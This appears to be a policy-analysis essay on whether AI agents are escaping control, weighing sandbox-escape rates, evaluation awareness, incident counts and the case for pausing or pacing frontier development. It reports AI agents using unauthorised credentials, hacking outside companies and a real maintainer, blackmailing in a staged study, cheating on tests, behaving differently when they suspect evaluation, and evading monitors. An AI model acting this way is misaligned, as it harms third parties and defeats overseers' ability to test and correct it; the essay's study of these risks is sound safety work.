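Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% on the measure of how readily a model picks the harmful tool. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave the harmful tools innocent names, such as replacing a name that mentioned forcing a "privilege escalation" with one about "direct log access". The tool's function and the warning about its consequences stayed the same, so much of o4-mini's caution was apparently a reaction to alarming words.

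The 79.0% figure is weak evidence about everyday use, because the test gives the agent a ready-made harmful option and makes the safe one fail. A real agent would usually have to find the harmful route itself, and it could often ask for help or try something else. Comparisons within the test, such as the effect of renaming a tool, are more reliable than the overall rate. The models also date from 2025 and are several generations old.

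Anthropic's sandbox tests are more recent and bear more directly on the question of control. Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Help Net Security reports 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

An advantage of this count is that it records actions, so nobody has to guess at motives. But it puts an agent that uses a password it happens to find to finish its work in the same category as one that wants to stay outside the sandbox. It would also leave out an agent that looked for a gap and found none. The fall from 39% is much too large to be chance in any test of reasonable size. The difference between 3.3% and 3.1% probably means nothing, because even with 1,000 scenarios per model, sampling error alone would be about half a percentage point on each of those two figures.

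### Too little and too much of a tendency

A percentage like 39% mixes the model's tendency with the situations that testers happened to choose. Exam designers have a similar problem, since a score of 70% means little until one knows how hard the questions were. Their solution, item response theory, estimates a person's ability and a question's difficulty separately. In a standard version, the chance of a correct answer is

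P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is ability, b is difficulty, and a sets how sharply the chance rises as ability passes difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1.

In this formula more ability always helps, which is wrong for many tendencies. An agent can be too cautious as well as too reckless. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

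P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the "ideal band" for a task. The factor A scales the curve so that its peak is 1, and the slope a is steeper when the band is narrow.

The paper illustrates this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the middle option is best. A reckless system chooses the 1% chance of $500, and an overcautious one takes the certain $10. The ideal band runs from −3 to 1 on the paper's scale of risk aversion. If the basic slope is 1, a system at −1, the middle of the band, always succeeds according to the formula. The success rate falls to 54% at the upper limit of 1, 17% at 2, and about 4% at 3.

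To measure a model, the researchers have GPT-4.1 assign each question a band. They then find the value of θ that makes the model's pattern of successes and failures most probable.

Researchers shifted the propensities of models from six families in one direction or the other, then estimated those propensities from one set of tasks. The estimates predicted how the models behaved on tasks the researchers had held back. Combining propensities with capabilities predicted behaviour better than using either alone.

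The four tendencies measured were a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and a habit of answering questions beyond one's knowledge, and none of them involves defying an operator. But the idea of a band, with a lower and an upper limit, fits persistence well. An agent that gives up at the first error is useless, and one that never gives up may end up attacking another company, as in July. The upper limit would be much lower on an impossible task than on a difficult one, and the agent may not be able to distinguish the two. Nobody has published this kind of measurement of persistence for the models in use now. It would also have to be repeated for each set-up, because instructions can shift θ, as the experiment showed.

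### Counting what agents have done

Records of real behaviour avoid the artificiality of staged tests, but they make it hard to say what the rate is a rate of.

Besides the incident at AISI, Anthropic knows of four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as severe.

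Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about 1 in 120 million, and three in 141,000 is 1 in 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or about 1 in 5, in AISI's July tests.

These figures don't all count the same behaviour, and one incident may involve more than one run. But they differ so much mainly because agents had more opportunity to attack in some settings than in others. Most of the 481 million transcripts presumably gave Claude no chance to attack anyone. In AISI's runs, the testers had turned on internet access and turned off the usual safeguards against hacking. The rate per opportunity would be more useful, but it's hard to calculate because the opportunities that an agent passed up are hard to count.

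Observed cases also exclude any that the monitors missed, so AISI describes its counts of cheating during capability tests as lower bounds. In the most striking case it caught, a configuration mistake had made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the system that was testing it. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

A few real cases can still change a judgement about risk. Anthropic cited its incidents when it raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low".

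### From a clean test to a million runs

Suppose an agent misbehaves on average once in every 100,000 runs. It would misbehave about 10 times in a million runs, but a test of 1,000 runs would have a 99% chance (0.99999^1,000) of finding no misbehavior.

Now suppose testers don't know the rate, and their 1,000 runs come back clean. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

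(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

The test therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. That would still allow up to 3,000 events in a million runs, though the true number could be 10 or zero. To show that the rate is probably below 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 runs without an event.

All of this assumes that the runs are independent, which fails when copies influence one another. For example, the million runs might consist of 1,000 groups of 1,000 agents, where agents in a group can exchange messages and all of them misbehave once one does. If each agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of misbehaving by itself, each group has about a 1% chance of containing an agent that does. About 10 groups would then misbehave, for a total of about 10,000 agents instead of 10. Testers who ran the agents one at a time would correctly measure how often an agent misbehaves by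 itself, but would underestimate the total by a factor of 1,000.

If 1,000 linked agents either all misbehave or all behave, testing the whole group at once provides only one observation. Putting 1 in place of 1,000 in the formula gives p = 0.95, so a clean result rules out only group failure rates above 95%. Ten clean groups would lower the bound to 26%.

Agents in real groups can behave differently from one another. In July some agents refused to join the attack, and one talked another out of a plan, so influence can restrain agents as well as spread bad behaviour. Copies can also fail together without any contact if they are all given the same broken task.

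### When a model suspects a test

A test is also weak evidence of how a model will behave in deployment if the model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model will misbehave rather than what it can do.

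The improvement in Anthropic's newer models is hard to interpret. In AISI's 100 hacking scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and it attacked the most. Later Anthropic models raised it much more often and attacked rarely or never. They may have learned to behave better, or to recognise this kind of test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In their own report, Järviniemi and colleagues say only that they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

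A model that concludes that the people and services around it are simulated may instead attack more freely than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate might overstate what it would do on the real internet. But the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, and in July Mythos 5 had wrongly called the maintainer simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that its surroundings are fake.

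A low rate of bad behavior in testing is weaker evidence if the model often suspects a test. If the model in the earlier clean test of 1,000 runs suspected a test in 96% of them and always behaved well when it did, only the other 40 runs would show how it acts without that suspicion. Forty clean runs give an upper bound of about 7%, so the ceiling for a million runs in which the model suspects nothing rises from 3,000 events to about 72,000.

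That is close to a worst case. A model can consider a possibility without acting on it, and some of those suspicions may have been passing thoughts. A model that suspected a test just as often in real work would behave just as well there. Some models do say they are in a simulation during real use. But an operator relying on this would need the model to keep mistaking real work for a test, even on long tasks where evidence that the work is real accumulates.

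Mythos 5.2's 3.1% result in the sandbox tests is reasonable evidence of how it behaves when it suspects it is being tested, but much weaker evidence of how it behaves otherwise.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without writing this in its reasoning, so Anthropic has also looked for such suspicions inside its models. It scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are not directly comparable with AISI's 96%, which came from different tests and did not require any effect on the model's choices.

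cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about how these suspicions change Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. The complaint seems fair. The most useful experiment would run the same scenarios with the suspicion strengthened and weakened, and report the difference.

### Whether harm needs intent

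The best-known staged scenario comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of what it called agentic misalignment. A model playing a company's assistant learned from an email that an employee who might get in the way of its objective was having an affair, and it blackmailed the employee. The study described models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions in pursuit of their goals".

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, object to both the set-up and the language of research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been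 prompting the signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues say that too many claims about scheming similarly rest on striking anecdotes, studies without control conditions, and loose theory.

Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material that the story in the blackmail study ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. Summerfield and colleagues accept that the result shows models can produce such behaviour, but think it reveals little about how often they would do so in a less contrived situation.

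They also suspect that much of the alarm comes from menacing cover stories. A model told both to finish a task and to shut down may waver between the two, which people find frightening. It might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and also told that another was better. As for intentions, they compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster without wanting to hurt anyone.

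These are good objections to treating a rate from a staged scenario as a forecast, but they apply less well to the evidence from 2026. Mythos 5 targeted a maintainer whom nobody had written into a story to tempt it. The follow-up by Järviniemi and colleagues also did much of what the critics had asked for, with eight models, 100 scenarios and controlled changes to what the model knew. (Järviniemi also co-wrote a 2024 paper that Summerfield and colleagues had criticised for calling a model's omission "spontaneous deception".) The main remaining limitation is that every scenario was a hacking challenge, in which a model already has orders to attack something. Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence that the results extend to other work.

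Their language is still open to the objection, since they conclude that Mythos 5 probably engages in a form of "motivated reasoning". They do tie the phrase to a measurement, by listing 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real and checking how often each model used them. In one such argument, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the maintainer's project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but a human who used such an assistant would have the same file.

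Mythos 5 made more of these invalid arguments than any other model, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so a lack of ability does not explain them. Every invalid argument in the experiment favoured the conclusion that would let the attack continue. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was human, so mistakes were always likely to favour the opposite conclusion.

Another reply to the critics is that harm does not require intent. The maintainer faced the same malicious code whether the agent had hostile aims, was playing a part, or had reasoned badly about who was real. In the July replay, models explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. An agent without hostile thoughts can even be harder to catch. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's after-the-fact monitor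 would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

Summerfield and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They accept that a capable model can be dangerous without any tendency to scheme, but consider this a different kind of risk because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. The July replay included a rough test of how compliant Mythos 5 was. When the researchers added a section to its summary telling it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 samples and attacked in the other three. The instruction clearly helped, but an operator running thousands of agents could not rely on it. It might have worked better coming directly from the user, as such instructions usually do.

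Intent matters more for what an agent does after it has broken the rules. If its only aim is to finish a task or raise its score, as seems to have been mostly true of the July agents, it has little reason to resist removal once the task is over. An agent with a lasting aim of its own would have a reason to hide and to return after being removed. The tests and incidents of 2026 show that current models sometimes act against their operators' instructions, especially when a task is hard. They have not shown a current model persistently opposing its operators from one task to the next. However, the results would look much the same if a model had such a tendency but suppressed it whenever it suspected it was being tested.

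## Whether the claim supports a pause or targeted safeguards

Some people who think current AI systems pose a risk of loss of control want companies to pause, which means halting the training or use of more capable models for a time or until some condition is met. Others respond to the same incidents by asking only for targeted safeguards, which are measures such as isolation, monitoring or access limits that address a specific danger while development continues. Pacing is a compromise that slows capability gains enough for safety work to keep up, without stopping them.

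A company can fix a security flaw in a sandbox without pausing AI development, so the case for a pause has to depend on a loss-of-control risk that safeguards can't address.

### The argument for a pause

Advocates seldom set out the whole argument in one place, but it goes roughly like this:

1. The danger comes from the model and not from its user, so limits on users do not reach it.
2. It can arise while a company is training a model or using it internally, before any release test.
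3. Nobody can learn from a failure that is beyond recovery, so people have to prevent the first one.
4. Tests may mislead, so a model that passes them may still be dangerous.
5. Capabilities are growing faster than the methods for making models safe, so what safety researchers lack is time.
6. Companies should therefore stop building more capable models until those methods have caught up.

Hardly any of this applies to the misuse of AI to make biological weapons. Several safeguards against that misuse don't require anyone to stop training models. Someone who wants a model's help with a pathogen has to ask for it, so the company can use a filter to block the answer. It can also restrict its most capable version to customers it has checked. Testers can find out how well the filter works by posing as attackers. If the filter fails, the attacker still needs materials and equipment. Narayanan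 and Kapoor point out in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that restricting those works whether the attacker learned the method from an AI model or from a website.

In July there was no outside attacker to filter or ban, because OpenAI's own staff had started the agents. Amodei (2026) draws a similar contrast in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that misuse depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them, while loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well anyone can see what it is doing internally, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

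The contrast is imperfect. A company's filters do nothing once it has published a model's weights. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) expects misuse and misalignment to become harder to tell apart. He thinks an agent that somebody trains and instructs to do harm is likely to go beyond what that person intended.

### How well the premises hold

Limits on users would not have stopped the July agents, but many safeguards don't depend on knowing who the attacker is. A well-secured server keeps out both AI agents and human criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defence against misaligned AI is to secure the networks and infrastructure that an AI system would have to break into to do serious damage. They also think automated bug-finding tends to favour defenders.

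One reply comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that some technologies favour the attacker, possibly including biological weapons. They add that even where defenders eventually win, there will probably be a period when AI can attack systems that defenders haven't finished securing. Pachocki thinks that period has begun and that there is little time to use the best available models to secure critical systems. But he considers the need for defensive AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly.

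The July intrusion leaves little doubt that danger can arise before release. This is a reason to apply safeguards earlier, inside the company, but justifying a halt takes a further argument. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI erred by judging the model's intent only once, at the start of the test. He proposes reassessing a long task each time the agent gains a new ability, and asking again which tools it should have and whether it should continue (Ramesh 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to reconsider the run on 27 June, when its responders found the message board.

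Events in July also counted against the usual argument that safeguards will be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. They write that if it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it, so a system like that would never come close to making an important decision. OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble three times, and each time the testing continued or soon resumed. The correction that Narayanan and Kapoor expect came only after the agents had broken into another company.

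Almost by definition, nobody can learn from an unrecoverable failure. People dispute whether recoverable failures will come first and teach the right lessons. The July incident was a recoverable failure, and OpenAI changed its practices because of it. But the lessons may not carry over to more capable models. Pachocki notes that the July agents followed a rule against manipulating people while breaking other rules that accompanied it, so the values they had been taught governed only part of their behavior. A more capable model could fail in situations where nobody has yet seen a failure.

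Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation would not settle much. This is an odd basis for opposing a slowdown, because if research can settle whether a danger is real, it seems sensible to do the research before building the technology. They could answer that researchers learn most about AI's risks by watching people use it.

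The possibility that tests mislead weakens both policies. Besides the problem of models that suspect a test, Pachocki reports that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on reading its models' written reasoning, for three reasons:

- The reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI has to supervise, and supervision could teach a model to hide things.
- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
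- Models are getting smarter even when they do not write their reasoning out.

This weakens the case for targeted safeguards, since OpenAI's main repair after July was to require this kind of monitoring. But someone also has to decide when a pause can end. Scher and colleagues, who accept that a halt might last decades, suggest waiting until alignment research has a years-long record of solving its problems and experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. If tests can't be trusted, it is hard to see how anyone would establish either condition. Isolation has an advantage here, because a sound sandbox holds whether or not the model behaved honestly in a test.

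People disagree most about whether safety methods are falling behind. Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra attacked more often than Sol in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking challenges, although it also often called the set-up fake. The field does not have a reliable measure of its progress if two such judgements can conflict.

Some researchers think existing alignment methods are nearly good enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Both had changed their minds by January 2026, before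 the summer's incidents.

### What the time would be for

Even if safety researchers need more time, a pause helps only if they can use it. Amodei opposed a pause when the idea circulated in 2023, arguing that nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He writes that studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

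He now thinks researchers would make good use of the time, because current models show the failures they want to understand. He believes that if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, alignment work in that time could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

This explains why someone could consistently reject a pause in 2023 and want to slow down in 2026. But by the same reasoning, if a year of research is worth more when the models are more like the dangerous ones, a year's delay in 2027 or 2028 may be worth more than a year's delay now. In *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project says it cares most about slowing down late, when the risk of going too fast is greater and smarter AI systems could help with the research. Some of its team thought starting aggressively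 at once was clearly good in expectation, while others thought it neutral or weakly good.

Scher and colleagues think it is too risky to wait for the best moment, because nobody has a reliable way to predict when a model will acquire dangerous capabilities. They also doubt the plan to have AI systems do alignment research, because early systems that could help may not be able to solve the hardest problems quickly, and more capable ones might themselves be misaligned.

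Pachocki raises a problem with any long halt. He writes that OpenAI's progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been tied to progress in AI as a whole. For example, researchers could only start monitoring written reasoning once they had models that reasoned in writing. If this pattern continues, safety research would also slow during a halt, though perhaps less than capabilities would.

### AI that helps to build AI

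The claim that time is running short depends largely on a feedback loop. A model that helps with a company's research lets the company finish the next model sooner, and that model can then do a larger share of the research. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that this trend, if it went far enough and had enough computing power, would lead to a system that designs and develops its own successor. The company added that this had not happened yet and was not inevitable.

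In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is rough because it uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, but only a very large error could account for the whole rise.

A simple calculation shows why a share of 26% is less dramatic than it sounds. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the work in no time at all and gives no help with the rest. The project then goes faster by a factor of

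1 / (1 − f)

At 26% the factor is about 1.35. It reaches 2 when AI does 50% of the work and 10 when AI does 90%, because only the work left to people limits the project's speed. In reality AI-led work also takes time, which lowers the factor, and Claude helps with the work that people lead, which raises it. The result still agrees fairly well with Anthropic's August risk report, which, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), described the company's research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

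Other figures look more impressive because they measure output. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview had increased their output fourfold, and Anthropic thinks the truth is somewhat lower. Besides writing code, researchers have to choose which experiment to run next, which is also slow. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, in The Next Web, describes an internal experiment in which Claude matched a human researcher's judgement at difficult points 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026.

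The loop matters to the case for a pause because it could leave safety researchers less time to study each generation before the next one arrives, and because it lets a hidden fault in one model affect its successors. Pausing only the big training runs would do little about either problem. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports modeling by the AI Futures Project in which delaying such a run by six weeks, while research continued, put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

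### What a pause would leave running

If today's models could cause an unrecoverable loss of control, the remedy would be to isolate or withdraw them, because halting training would leave them running.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a company has already trained a system that could do catastrophic harm just by running, governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training. Their plan, the most thorough published plan for a halt, does not attempt this because the controls would be more invasive. It assumes that nobody has yet built such a system, and it keeps current applications available on the assumption that they are safe. The plan therefore offers little to people who believe that today's models are already capable of catastrophe.

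One simple way to enforce a pause could even increase the use of existing models. The AI Futures Project suggests that a government could require companies to spend all their computing power on running existing models for outside customers. A company that had split its computing power equally between customers and development would then have twice as much for customers. If it used all of that, and each run carried the same small chance of a breach as before, the expected number of breaches among customers would double.

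But the rule would also stop companies from running agents internally, where the agents usually have more access and fewer protections. On balance, the rule would probably make current models safer, but only because it would take them out of the most dangerous setting, and a company could do that without pausing anything else.

The AI Futures Project also considers what a company should do if it catches a model trying to align its successor to itself. Its team writes that slowing down would probably help, but "what you really want is to un-deploy the misaligned model" until good protections are in place. Some lawmakers have also targeted existing models. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill whose sponsors Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #179 Part 2*, deals with an advanced model that has already escaped its guardrails.

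The three readings of the claim about current systems therefore support different measures.

| What the claim means | Measures it supports most directly | What a halt to training would add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control has already failed in limited ways | Isolation, monitoring, and stopping runs that go wrong | Time to make repairs |
| Control could now fail beyond recovery | Isolating or withdrawing existing models, and guarding their weights | No protection from existing models, but no stronger ones either |
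| Current systems make a later failure likelier | Pacing or a pause, and limits on AI's role in AI research | Most of its benefit |

Advocates of a pause often argue that if companies cannot contain the agents they have, they will not contain stronger ones. This is reasonable, but it assumes that containment will improve more slowly than the agents do. There is evidence against that assumption, since OpenAI saw a hundredfold reduction in attacks when it ran its model with the usual protections. But the agents also found a new way out within two days of a repair, which supports it.

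### Halting, pacing, hardening or racing

People who want a halt until safety is shown disagree about what should stop. PauseAI, a volunteer movement, wants an international pause on training the most advanced models until developers have proved them safe, according to the Longterm Wiki. Signatories of the narrower superintelligence statement of October 2025, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, says this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

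Taken literally, the statement would let companies keep training better models until just short of superintelligence, which works only if someone can tell where that point is.

MIRI's plan avoids this problem by stopping much earlier. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitors those above 10²². Owners would have to move any cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. The training limit is low by current standards, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

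The plan also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues call normally a bad idea. Their reason is that better methods have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, someone could train a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 within the legal limit after

ln 4 / ln 3 ≈ 1.26 years

or about 15 months. A model that now needs 10²⁵ operations would fit within the limit after about 25 months. Without limits on research, the ban on large training runs would soon stop doing its job.

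Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also say that the political will for it does not exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) allows members, as a last resort, to use targeted cyber or military operations against a facility developing superintelligence, which many governments would find hard to accept. MIRI responds that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify all of this.

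Pacing would require much less than a pause. Amodei says companies could keep training models but would take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and let outside evaluators confirm that they had. He wants evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to braking and pacing to not fitting a rocket engine to a car already doing 65 miles an hour.

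Many people in the industry now want at least the option of slowing down. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the July statement, which asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing down. Anthropic said in June that the world would benefit from being able "to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Pachocki goes further, hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share minimum safety standards. He wants governments or outside auditors to enforce such standards as a condition of further development.

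Amodei still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons in his November essay: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Lifland disputes the last reason. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, but Lifland thinks reducing them that far would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but he considers Anthropic's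 standard of safety "woefully inadequate" for a company that is racing to build superintelligence.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project proposes a verified agreement between the United States and China that would prohibit rapid, AI-driven acceleration of AI research. Under the agreement, progress would continue at roughly its historical pace and reach superintelligence around 2040, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

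Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient than slow AI development. They favour early warning systems, reporting of AI failures, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders who want to use AI. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies or countries, partly because many products would then depend on the same few models. One flaw could affect them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. They also argue that only those companies' employees would have the access needed for the deepest safety research, and that defenders elsewhere might lose useful tools.

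This is a serious argument against some kinds of pause, especially one that leaves a single protected developer, but it is weaker against a halt that applies to everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that some of their measures, such as encouraging openly available models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control if their view of the technology is wrong. Most of their other measures would help whether or not they are right, and someone who wants a pause has no reason to oppose them.

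Resilience can even be a reason to slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of fast progress, said after the July intrusion that companies might have to pace development to give society time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If defences take years to build and attacks improve in months, the people building defences need time as much as alignment researchers do.

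One complaint from opponents of slowing down is that Anthropic is insincere. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, wrote that Anthropic warns of disaster and then races ahead anyway: "you want the government to save us from... you". Outlook Business also reports that Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, thinks Anthropic was promoting an option it did not intend to use, with its stock market launch in mind. Anthropic does have a commercial interest, since rules it can afford may burden smaller rivals. But its motives have no bearing on whether its models could escape control, and Lifland and MIRI, who have no AI product to sell, want stricter measures than Anthropic does.

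The other objection to a pause is that rivals will not pause. In September 2026, Axios reported, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that losing the lead to China would make everything else irrelevant.

The American lead over China is short enough to constrain a pause by the United States alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into such a pause. The AI Futures Project put the lead at 4 to 8 months but thought that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. It adds that American companies are far from being able to prevent a foreign state from stealing their models. If China can steal each new model soon after it is built, the United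 States gains little by racing ahead, and a slowdown might even lengthen its lead if companies used the time to improve their security.

Whether an agreement is possible depends partly on how each government sees the risk. Axios compares the AI companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so an agreement needs enforcement. In MIRI's account, by contrast, nobody gains from building a machine that goes rogue, but states don't want to fall behind. Governments that believed this would each prefer to hold back as long as the other did too, and their main problem would be checking that the other had. A government that doubts the danger sees only the advantage of being first. Trust is low for now. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China called the idea a "Cold War tactic".

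### When a pause would pay

The disagreement about rivals fits into a simple comparison. A pause is worth its cost if

Δp × L > C + Δr × L

where Δp is the amount by which the pause lowers the probability of disaster, L is the loss if disaster happens, C is the cost of delay, and Δr is the probability of disaster that the pause adds by letting less careful rivals catch up.

Suppose that a one-year pause would lower the probability of disaster by 1 percentage point, that the delay would cost $2 trillion, and that a disaster would cost $550 trillion. The last figure is the one Stix and colleagues used for the worst scenario in their review, and the other numbers are invented. The cost of delay includes more than lost profits. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later, and delaying medical research would mean more deaths like that. The benefit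 of the pause is 0.01 × $550 trillion, or $5.5 trillion, but whether the pause is worthwhile also depends on how much risk rivals add.

| Risk added by rivals | Cost of that risk | Net benefit of the pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | $3.5 trillion |
| 0.5 percentage points | $2.75 trillion | $0.75 trillion |
| 0.64 percentage points | $3.5 trillion | About zero |
| 0.75 percentage points | $4.1 trillion | −$0.6 trillion |
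| 1 percentage point | $5.5 trillion | −$2 trillion |

The sign changes at about 0.64 percentage points. With a loss this large, the $2 trillion cost of delay equals only 0.36 points of risk, so the answer depends mostly on whether the pause lowers the total risk after rivals respond. Bessent and Lifland disagree about that. An agreement that included China would lower the added risk, which is why nearly everyone who wants a long pause also wants a treaty.

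For someone who starts from a higher estimate of the risk, the benefits of delay clearly exceed the costs. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which pacing AI development according to outside risk assessments, while staying ahead of China, cuts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to around 40%. Its team is highly uncertain and offers these figures only as an illustration. A reduction of 35 percentage points would be worth about $190 trillion, far more than any plausible cost of delay.

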